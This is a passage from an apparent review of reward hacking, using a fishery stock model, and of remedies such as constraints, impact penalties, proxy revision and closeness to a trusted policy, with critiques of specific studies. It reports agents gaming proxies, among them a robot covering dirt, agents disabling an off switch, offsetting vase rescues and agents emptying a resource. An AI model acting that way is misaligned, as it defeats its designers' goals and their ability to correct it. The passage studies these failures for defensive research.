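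The exact shape of the curve is less certain. For the smallest proxy, $\log M$ fitted about equally well, and slightly better when the comparisons were noisy. The experiment does rule out growth close to proportional to $M$, or even to $\sqrt{M}$. Aouad and colleagues conclude that designers should increase optimisation only in proportion to the logarithm of the amount of preference data they have. Their "true" reward is a model's score, and they have not yet tested the result with human preferences or by training the agent.

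Only the proxy changes in this design, while the prompts, candidate answers and true reward function stay the same. Any difference in the true reward obtained must therefore come from the proxy, which is a major advantage over the experiments with stocks.

The experiment cannot show depletion over time, however, because the answer chosen for one prompt doesn't affect the next prompt or the answers available for it. If too large an $N$ leads to a bad answer, a smaller $N$ on the next prompt avoids the problem. In the newsletter example, this kind of test would record a loss of 1 instead of 100. A single answer might still involve a trade-off within a fixed budget, for instance if polite phrases took up space that the user needed for information. But the experiment gives each answer one overall score, so it doesn't show such trade-offs either.

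### The missing comparison

None of the experiments above changes only the proxy while holding a stock's dynamics fixed. Pan and colleagues vary the proxy but include no stock for the agent to use up. GovSim has a stock, but its main tests give every agent the same kind of reward, and the one test with a different goal also adds a newcomer. BioBlue has no rival agents, but it doesn't compare a complete reward with an incomplete one. Wang and colleagues' survey of reward hacking sorts cases by what the agent exploits: superficial features of an answer, shortcuts in its reasoning, the evaluator, or the tools and tests around it. An agent that empties a lake to maximise an accurately measured catch fits none of these categories well, which may be one reason researchers have rarely tested for this failure separately.

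A small change to GovSim's lake scenario could provide the comparison. One agent would fish the lake alone, knowing that month twelve is the last. Half the runs would score it on tonnes caught, and the other half would add a bonus of 200 if at least 50 tonnes remain at the end. The score with the bonus is the true reward in all runs.

| Score | Best plan | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
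| Catch only | Take 50 tonnes for eleven months, then all 100 | 650 | 650 |
| Catch plus bonus | Take 50 tonnes every month | 800 | 800 |

If an agent emptied the lake in the last month only when scored on catch, that would show that the proxy was the cause. If it did so under both scores, it would be making an error, since the bonus is worth more than the extra fish. Emptying the lake earlier would suggest short-sightedness or a miscalculation, and rivalry could not be a factor. The researchers could also check that each agent understands the lake by asking it beforehand how much it can catch without reducing the stock.

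A test like this would still leave out training. The prompts in GovSim and BioBlue describe the reward to the language models, but nobody trained the models to maximise it. A model that leaves fish in the lake when given such a prompt may be following ordinary ideas about good conduct, which further training on catch alone might weaken. To find out, researchers would have to train copies of the same model on each score and compare them at several stages, since Pan and colleagues found that true reward can rise before it falls.

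## Methods for protecting an essential resource

The renewable stock model allows a direct comparison of remedies. At a discount factor of 0.90, an agent scored on its harvest empties the sea and earns a true return of 100. Always leaving 20 tonnes, just enough for the designers' bonus, would earn 114.4. A remedy should recover as much of the 14.4 difference as possible without requiring knowledge that the designers lack.

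### Limits and penalties for a known resource

The designers could forbid any catch that leaves less than a set amount of fish. They could instead subtract a penalty from the reward at each step for every tonne the stock is below its full 100.

| Remedy | Remaining stock | True return |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 100.0 |
| Hard limit at 15 tonnes | 15 | 96.5 |
| Hard limit at 20 tonnes | 20 | 114.4 |
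| Hard limit at 30 tonnes | 30 | 108.9 |
| Penalty of 0.02 per missing tonne | 5.6 | 99.2 |
| Penalty of 0.05 per missing tonne | 22.2 | 113.3 |
| Penalty of 0.2 per missing tonne | 100 | 20.0 |

The hard limit at 20 tonnes recovers the whole loss, but the designers have to know that fish are the resource and that 20 tonnes is the threshold. An agent that gains nothing by leaving fish in the sea always fishes the stock down to the limit, so a limit 5 tonnes too low causes a loss of 17.9. A limit 10 tonnes too high causes a loss of only 5.5, so designers who are unsure of the threshold should choose a higher limit.

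Designers can set the penalty without knowing the exact threshold, but only penalties between about 0.046 and 0.085 per missing tonne improve on having no penalty. With a penalty of $p$ per missing tonne, the slope condition from the stock model gives a remaining stock of $(p - 0.01)/0.0018$, limited to the range from 0 to 100. At 0.02, the agent leaves too few fish for the bonus, and the designers are slightly worse off than with no penalty. At 0.2, no catch is worth the penalty, so the agent never fishes.

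That range also depends on how fast the fish breed. If a small stock grew by at most 5% per step instead of 10%, a penalty of 0.05 would no longer stop the agent from emptying the sea, but the hard limit would still leave 20 tonnes.

A constrained Markov decision process generalises the hard limit. It adds a cost function $C$ and a cap $K$, and the agent solves

$$\max_\pi \; J_{\tilde{R}}(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) \le K,$$

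where $J_C$ is the expected discounted sum of costs. A common method of solving it subtracts $\lambda$ times the cost from the reward. The algorithm raises the weight $\lambda$ while the agent exceeds the cap and lowers it when the agent is safely below.

In the fishery, suppose the penalty is 1 for every step that leaves fewer than 20 tonnes. Emptying the sea gives the agent 0.56 more reward per step than leaving 20 tonnes, so any weight $\lambda$ above 0.56 is enough to deter it. A weight of 100 does no more harm than a weight of 1, because leaving more than 20 tonnes doesn't reduce the penalty further. Penalising the agent for crossing the threshold is much safer than penalising it for each missing tonne, provided the designers know the threshold.

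A cap above zero still lets the agent empty the sea, because it limits only the expected, discounted total cost. An empty sea has a total cost of 10, so with $K = 1$ the agent may empty it at once with probability 0.1, or keep 20 tonnes for 22 steps and then take everything. Laidlaw and colleagues object more generally that constraints only move the difficulty from designing a reward to designing the constraints.

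### A constrained cleaning robot

Osei (2026), in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, tests a remedy of this kind on a simulated robot. The robot moves around a 25-cell grid with dirt in four cells and a disposal bin in another. It can vacuum up one piece of dirt at a time and carry it to the bin, or cover dirt with a rug. The proxy reward comes from a cheap sensor that counts cells that don't look dirty. The true reward counts the pieces that reach the bin.

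The robot can therefore raise the proxy without doing its job, either by covering dirt or by picking it up and never delivering it. After 500 training episodes on the proxy alone, the robot covered two pieces of dirt and delivered none, and the sensor read 23 out of a possible 24.

As a remedy, Osei defines a cost of 1 for each piece the robot covers and another 1 if it is still carrying dirt when the episode ends. The training reward subtracts twice this cost. The retrained robot covered nothing and delivered two pieces, and its sensor reading was the same, at 23.

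Osei also proves that the rise in the sensor reading over an episode equals the true reward plus the cost. This follows because the equality holds for each piece separately.

| What happens to a piece of dirt | Rise in sensor reading | True reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot delivers it | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| The robot covers it | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| The robot still carries it at the end | 1 | 0 | 1 |
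| The robot leaves it on the floor | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the cost could never exceed $K$, the true reward in every episode would be at least the rise in the reading minus $K$. This guarantee limits how misleading the sensor can be, but it doesn't ensure that the robot cleans, because a robot that never touches any dirt also satisfies it. Osei trained with a fixed penalty rather than a hard cap, so the experiment doesn't test the guarantee. The proof also assumes that the robot carries only one piece at a time and that every piece has exactly one fate.

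Osei writes that the retrained robot neither covers nor abandons dirt, but its episode has a cost of 1 with no covering, so the robot must have ended the episode still holding dirt. Discounting may be part of the reason, because picking up a piece gives a reward of 1 immediately, whereas the penalty of 2 comes only at the end. At Osei's discount factor of 0.95, picking up dirt gives a net gain whenever at least 14 steps remain, even if the robot never delivers it. The first robot's figures are also inconsistent, since its final reading of 23 implies a rise of 3 from the starting value of 20, but the accounting lists a rise of 2.

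Besides the penalty, the retrained robot had 800 episodes instead of 500, and demonstrations of honest cleaning made up half of each training batch. In an earlier version, new experience gradually overwrote the demonstrations, and the robot's true reward fell back towards that of the first robot. The penalty may well have stopped the covering, but the demonstrations seem to have been necessary for the deliveries. Osei trained and tested on a single layout, and dirt is not a resource that runs out, so the study is better evidence that constraints can block known exploits than that they can protect a stock.

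### Penalties for impact on anything

Constraints work well when the designers know what to protect. For cases where they don't, researchers have proposed impact penalties, which discourage an agent from changing the world more than its task requires. The agent receives its proxy reward minus $\lambda\, d(x; x')$, where $d$ measures how far the current state $x$ is from a baseline state $x'$.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, measure this departure by the states the agent can no longer reach. Let $\rho(x; y)$ be the reachability of state $y$ from state $x$. It is the highest expected value of $\gamma_r^{N}$ that any policy achieves, where $N$ is the number of steps taken to get from $x$ to $y$ and $\gamma_r$ is a discount factor of at most 1. With $n$ states in total, relative reachability is

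$$d_{RR}(x; x') = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{y} \max\big(\rho(x'; y) - \rho(x; y),\, 0\big).$$

Earlier methods penalised an agent based only on whether it could return to its starting state. Breaking one vase then incurs the same penalty as breaking a hundred, so an agent that must break something has no reason to avoid breaking more. The relative reachability penalty increases with each additional state that becomes unreachable.

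With $\gamma_r = 1$, relative reachability penalises only permanent losses. A stock of one tonne can grow back, so the measure treats a sea with one tonne of fish almost like a full one. In the stock model, a small penalty would make the agent leave one tonne. The species would survive, but the designers' bonus would still be lost. The stock would need 34 steps without fishing to reach 20 tonnes again. Setting $\gamma_r$ below 1 also penalises slow recovery.

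The choice of baseline creates problems of its own. Krakovna and colleagues compare three:

- The *starting state* is the simplest. In a simulated restaurant, an agent with this baseline took a dish off a conveyor belt so that a customer couldn't eat it, because eating the dish would have changed the world permanently.
- The *inaction* baseline is the state that would have resulted if the agent had never acted. It prevents the interference, but some agents rescued a vase from a conveyor belt, collected the reward, and put the vase back to break, as it would have done without them. The researchers call this offsetting.
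- The *stepwise inaction* baseline compares each action with doing nothing at that step. It removes the incentive for offsetting because each change counts only once.

The stepwise comparison can miss delayed harm, so it usually needs a model that projects both states forward under inaction. Defining inaction is also hard. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a car on a winding road, where doing nothing leads to a crash. If the crash is the baseline, spilling coffee in the car counts as no change.

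### Preserving the ability to pursue other goals

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, start from the fact that designers can correct a reward function but cannot always correct the damage. They therefore want the agent to remain able to pursue whatever the corrected reward turns out to be. Their method, attainable utility preservation, uses a set of auxiliary reward functions $R_1, \dots, R_m$, which may be random. For each of them, $Q_i(x, a)$ is the best discounted return available after taking action $a$ in state $x$. With $\varnothing$ for doing nothing, the agent maximises

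$$\tilde{R}(x,a) - \lambda\, \frac{\sum_i |Q_i(x,a) - Q_i(x,\varnothing)|}{\sum_i Q_i(x,\varnothing)}.$$

The penalty counts gains in ability as well as losses. An agent that avoids being switched off becomes more able to pursue almost any goal, so a penalty on losses alone would not discourage this.

Turner and colleagues tested the method in five small grid environments, using 30 random auxiliary rewards by default. The table shows which agents achieved the best outcome. Relative reachability in the table uses the inaction baseline.

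| Behaviour to avoid | Attainable utility | Relative reachability | No penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a crate into a corner for good | Yes | Yes | No |
| Bumping into a person | Yes | Yes | No |
| Disabling an off switch | Yes | No | No |
| Rescuing a vase and then breaking it | Yes | No | Yes |
| Stopping a pallet on its way to a person | Yes | Yes | Yes |

As few as five random auxiliary rewards were enough to prevent side effects in the crate environment. This supports the idea that the ability to pursue one goal goes along with the ability to pursue many others.

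Turner and colleagues also report failures. If $\lambda$ exceeds 1, the agent never finishes its task, because finishing ends the episode and its ability to pursue anything else. A version that learned without a model of the environment disabled the off switch, because disabling it immediately rather than one step later changes the agent's attainable return by only 1. At their discount factor of 0.996, a comparison with actually being off would have given a difference of 250.

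The stepwise baseline has a further weakness when the stock can be exhausted. Suppose the only auxiliary reward is for fish landed at a second port. With a discount factor of 0.90, landing the whole stock at the next step maximises this reward, so the penalty before weighting is the fraction by which today's catch reduces the next step's stock. The table gives discounted totals.

| Plan | Proxy return | Penalty, stepwise baseline | Penalty, inaction baseline |
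|---|---|---|---|
| Empty the sea | 100 | 1 | 10 |
| Always leave 20 tonnes | 94.4 | 1.44 | 7.84 |

With the stepwise baseline, the agent incurs a penalty only once for emptying the sea, because of the same feature that prevents offsetting. An agent that leaves 20 tonnes incurs a small penalty every year for its sustainable catch, and the total is larger. Emptying the sea therefore brings both a higher reward and a lower total penalty, so no value of $\lambda$ makes the agent prefer to leave 20 tonnes. With the inaction baseline, the agent incurs a penalty for the missing fish at every step, and a weight of 4.4 leads it to leave about 20.3 tonnes.

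### Rewarding possible future tasks

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, return to a baseline that runs from the start of the episode. They argue that side effects matter because people may want something else done in the same environment later. The agent earns an extra reward for remaining able to complete a future task, which the method draws at random from all possible goal states:

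$$r_{\text{aux}}(x, x') = \lambda\, D(x) \sum_i F(i)\, \mathbb{E}\Big[\gamma^{\max(N_i(x),\, N_i(x'))}\Big].$$

$F(i)$ is the probability of task $i$, and $N_i(x)$ is the number of steps needed to complete it from state $x$. $D(x)$ is 1 if the current task has ended and $1-\gamma$ otherwise. The baseline state $x'$ is the state that would have been reached by now under a default policy, such as doing nothing. Because of the maximum, the agent earns no extra reward for preserving the possibility of a task that would have become impossible under the default policy. For example, it has no reason to take food from a person who is about to eat it.

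The paper proves that, in deterministic environments, the baseline removes the incentive to interfere. In its grid experiments, agents without the baseline interfered, while agents with it avoided both interference and side effects. Rewarding reversibility alone failed when the task required an irreversible action.

The following example shows why the baseline starts at the beginning of the episode. An agent must open a door to leave for the shop, and if it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. Under the stepwise baseline, the agent receives a penalty for the predicted breakage when it opens the door. After that, the broken vase is part of the default outcome, so the agent gets no reward for closing the door. A baseline that starts at the beginning of the episode gives the agent a reason to close it.

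This baseline probably brings back offsetting. In a deterministic environment, the method creates the same incentives as relative reachability with an inaction baseline, which led some discounted agents to put the rescued vase back. The method also assumes someone has supplied a suitable default policy. Every penalty in this family measures what the agent could still achieve, which may differ from what its designers could achieve. For example, a company depends on its customers' goodwill, but a capable agent might not need it.

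The weight $\lambda$ remains difficult to choose. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) adjusts it while the agent operates, and extends attainable utility preservation to arbitrary scoring functions. The method guarantees a limit on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes. This is useful when the designers can absorb errors, but even a low rate may be too high for an irreplaceable stock, since a 1% chance of emptying the sea in each step amounts to about a 63% chance over 100 steps.

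### Holding attributes fixed and revising the proxy

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that several remedies work in their fixed-budget model. They keep the conditions under which an incomplete proxy can do unlimited harm, and also assume that the true utility is concave and the budget constraint is convex.

If the agent cannot change the unmentioned attributes at all, their Proposition 2 shows that every gain in proxy utility is an equal gain in true utility. This result requires the proxy to score the mentioned attributes as the true utility does when the unmentioned ones are at their starting values. But this protection can prevent improvement. In the recommendation example, the system starts at $(1, 1, 7, 7)$ for ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Holding the last two at 7 uses 98 of the 100 units in the budget. The system can't improve on $(1,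 1)$ for ad revenue and engagement quality with the remaining 2 units, so true utility stays at 16, although 20 was possible.

Another remedy is to revise the proxy regularly, but this guarantees nothing on its own. Before the first revision, a wasteful agent could destroy a large amount of an attribute the proxy omits for a tiny gain in one it includes. By Proposition 3, switching such an agent off immediately gives the best worst-case result.

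Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume an *efficient* agent, which never disturbs an attribute more than its proxy gain requires. It may still reduce diversity, but only as far as needed to increase revenue or engagement. Theorem 3 shows that if the designers reward the attributes with the highest sensitivity, meaning those that yield the most true utility per unit of budget, any increase in the proxy increases true utility within some neighbourhood of the current state.

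In the example, the sensitivity of an attribute with value $x_i$ is $1/(2x_i)$. At the start, revenue and engagement each have a sensitivity of 1/2, while diversity and well-being each have 1/14, so rewarding revenue and engagement is right at first. At $(5, 5, 5, 5)$ all four sensitivities are equal, and increasing revenue and engagement further does harm.

Proposition 4 also requires the agent to move slowly enough that it cannot leave the neighbourhood before the designers next review the proxy. If the recommendation system moves one unit of distance a day along the path described earlier, true utility peaks after about 6.4 days and is back at its starting value after 12.9. Designers who reviewed the system on day 6 would find that true utility had risen by almost 4, but if they waited two weeks, it would already have fallen below its starting value.

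Proposition 5 combines the two remedies. At each review, the designers reward the most and the least sensitive attributes, and the agent holds all the others fixed. In the example, the system trades diversity for revenue and reaches $(5, 1, 5, 7)$, then trades well-being for engagement and reaches $(5, 5, 5, 5)$. True utility rises from 16 to 18 to 20, the best possible. The proposition guarantees that this process converges to an optimum in general, but it requires the assumptions of both methods. The designers must also be able to rank every attribute by sensitivity, including community well-being, which they can hardly measure.

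The results also depend on attributes being able to recover. If the designers of the recommendation system find diversity too low, they can reward it and it will rise again. But revising the proxy cannot bring fish back once the sea is empty, and at a discount factor of 0.90 the agent empties it in one step. Limiting the agent's speed would help here too. If it could land at most 10 tonnes per step, the remaining stock would not fall below 20 until the tenth catch, so the designers would have nine steps to notice the decline and change the reward.

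### Staying close to a trusted policy

Other methods restrain optimisation itself, as early stopping does, so that the agent never gets far enough to exploit the proxy's faults. Laidlaw and colleagues penalise an agent for departing from a trusted base policy. Developers of language models already do this, but they usually compare the probabilities that the two policies give to each action. Laidlaw and colleagues compare occupancy measures instead. The occupancy measure $\mu_\pi(x,a)$ is the discounted share of time that policy $\pi$ spends in state $x$ taking action $a$, so it extends the state-visit distribution to actions. They measure the difference from the base policy's occupancy $\mu_0$ with the chi-squared divergence,

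$$\chi^2 = \sum_{x,a} \mu_0(x,a) \left(\frac{\mu_\pi(x,a)}{\mu_0(x,a)} - 1\right)^2.$$

A short derivation shows how this protects the true reward. Suppose the proxy and true rewards have a correlation $r > 0$ over the base policy's behaviour.

1. Measure both rewards in standard deviations under the base policy. The proxy is then $r$ times the true reward plus $\sqrt{1-r^2}$ times an error term, which has a standard deviation of 1.
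2. Moving from the base policy to $\pi$ can change the average of the error term by at most $\sqrt{\chi^2}$ (the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality).
3. If $\tilde{\Delta}$ is the resulting gain in proxy reward and $\Delta$ the gain in true reward, then

$$\Delta \ge \frac{1}{r}\left(\tilde{\Delta} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right).$$

With a correlation of $r = 0.8$ and a departure of $\chi^2 = 1$, any proxy gain above 0.6 standard deviations guarantees an improvement in true reward. If the correlation is weaker, the guarantee requires a larger proxy gain or a smaller departure.

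When a resource can run out, it matters whether a penalty compares actions or states. Suppose the base policy is a cautious fishing crew with a 0.1% chance of emptying the sea in each step. An agent that empties it at once takes one very unusual action but can then act just as the crew would in an empty sea, so a penalty on actions applies only once. The occupancy measure captures the full difference in how long each spends in an empty sea. At a discount factor of 0.90, this is 90% of discounted time for the agent and only about 0.9% for the crew.

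Laidlaw and colleagues tested these penalties on traffic control, pandemic policy, insulin dosing and a language model trained on human preferences. In all four, penalising differences in occupancy gave a better true reward than penalising differences in actions. In some environments, they had difficulty tuning the action-based penalty to prevent reward hacking while still allowing a useful improvement. Results with the chi-squared version also depended less on the exact penalty weight than results with the more usual Kullback–Leibler divergence. The traffic, pandemic and insulin tasks come from Pan and colleagues' study. None of those three has a stock that the agent can convert into proxy reward, so the advantage for stocks remains a prediction.

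The method protects the resource only as well as its base policy does. If the crew had been overfishing, an agent that stayed close to the crew's policy would overfish too. A cautious base policy can also rule out a better plan. At a discount factor of 0.90, a crew that always leaves 80 tonnes gets a true return of 54, while the plan that leaves 20 tonnes gets 114.4. The crew never visits the 20-tonne state, so the divergence is infinite and the agent cannot adopt the better plan at any penalty weight.

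### Discounting uncertain reward

An agent could also give less weight to rewards that look unreliable. Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, trains several value estimators and collects several reward ratings for each action. The agent then picks the action with the highest score,

$$\frac{\mu(x,a)}{1 + \lambda\big(w_m\,\sigma_m(x,a) + w_h\,\sigma_h(x,a)\big)},$$

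where $\mu$ is the average estimated value, $\sigma_m$ is the disagreement among the estimators, $\sigma_h$ is the disagreement among the raters, and $w_m$ and $w_h$ are weights.

In the main experiment, an agent crosses a grid towards a goal worth 10, but a trap offers a proxy reward of 4. An ordinary learner visited the trap 16.2 times per episode late in training, while the new method brought visits close to zero. Visits rose to 4 when the agent ignored uncertainty from the raters and to 9 when it ignored uncertainty from the estimators. Measuring uncertainty without acting on it barely helped. On a larger grid, the method reduced trap visits by 93.6% compared with a standard deep learning agent.

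The results are weaker evidence than they appear. The raters are simulated, and Singha programmed one to give erratic ratings specifically to the traps, so disagreement marks the traps by design. The agent's average true return was still negative, at −4.0 compared with −19.8 for the ordinary learner, so it avoided the trap better than it pursued the goal. Singha also reports a gap of 3.2 between observed and true returns, but the listed averages of 9.1 and −4.0 differ by 13.1. Two tables give different trap counts, 10 and 274, for what appears to be the same large grid.

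The formula has a flaw when values are negative. Dividing −10 by 2 gives −5, so uncertainty makes a bad action look better. Singha's proofs that the score behaves sensibly assume a positive value.

More fundamentally, the method assumes that the reward is least certain where it is most wrong. In the fishery, the scales weigh the catch accurately, every estimator can learn its value, and raters asked about the catch would agree with each other. Leaving the designers' bonus out of the reward does not make the reward uncertain, so the agent would still catch all the fish. Raters could help only if they judged the state of the sea as well as the catch.

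Krakovna and colleagues identify a similar limit in inverse reward design, an earlier method that treats the stated reward as evidence about the true one. The agent considers other rewards that would have fitted its training environment equally well, which makes it cautious in unfamiliar situations. But the method assumes that the stated reward was correct in training. If the designers had left the fish out of that reward, the agent would have no reason to doubt it.

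### What each method must know beforehand

The methods differ most in what the designers must supply before the agent starts.

| Method | What the designers must supply |
|---|---|
| Hard limit | The resource, a way to measure it and a safe level |
| Penalty per missing unit | The resource and a weight suited to its growth and the agent's discount factor |
| Constraint on behaviour | A list of harmful behaviours and a way to detect each one |
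| Impact penalty | A default course of action, an estimate of what remains achievable and a weight |
| Fixed attributes | A way to keep everything outside the proxy unchanged |
| Regular revision | The current sensitivity of every attribute, an efficient agent and time to react |
| Closeness to a trusted policy | A policy that already preserves the resource |
| Discounting uncertain reward | Estimators or raters who disagree where the reward is wrong |

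Designers who can identify the resource do best with a hard minimum on how much of it must remain, set high if they are unsure how much the true goal needs. Limiting how fast the agent can use the resource also helps, because it gives designers time to discover that their estimate was wrong.

When nobody has identified the resource that needs protecting, keeping the agent close to a trusted policy requires the least foresight. A crew that has fished the same waters for decades without emptying them may never have worked out what it was protecting, but an agent that stays close to the crew's pattern of states protects it too. Impact penalties don't require a trusted policy, but the designers must choose a baseline that keeps the penalty in place for as long as the damage lasts.
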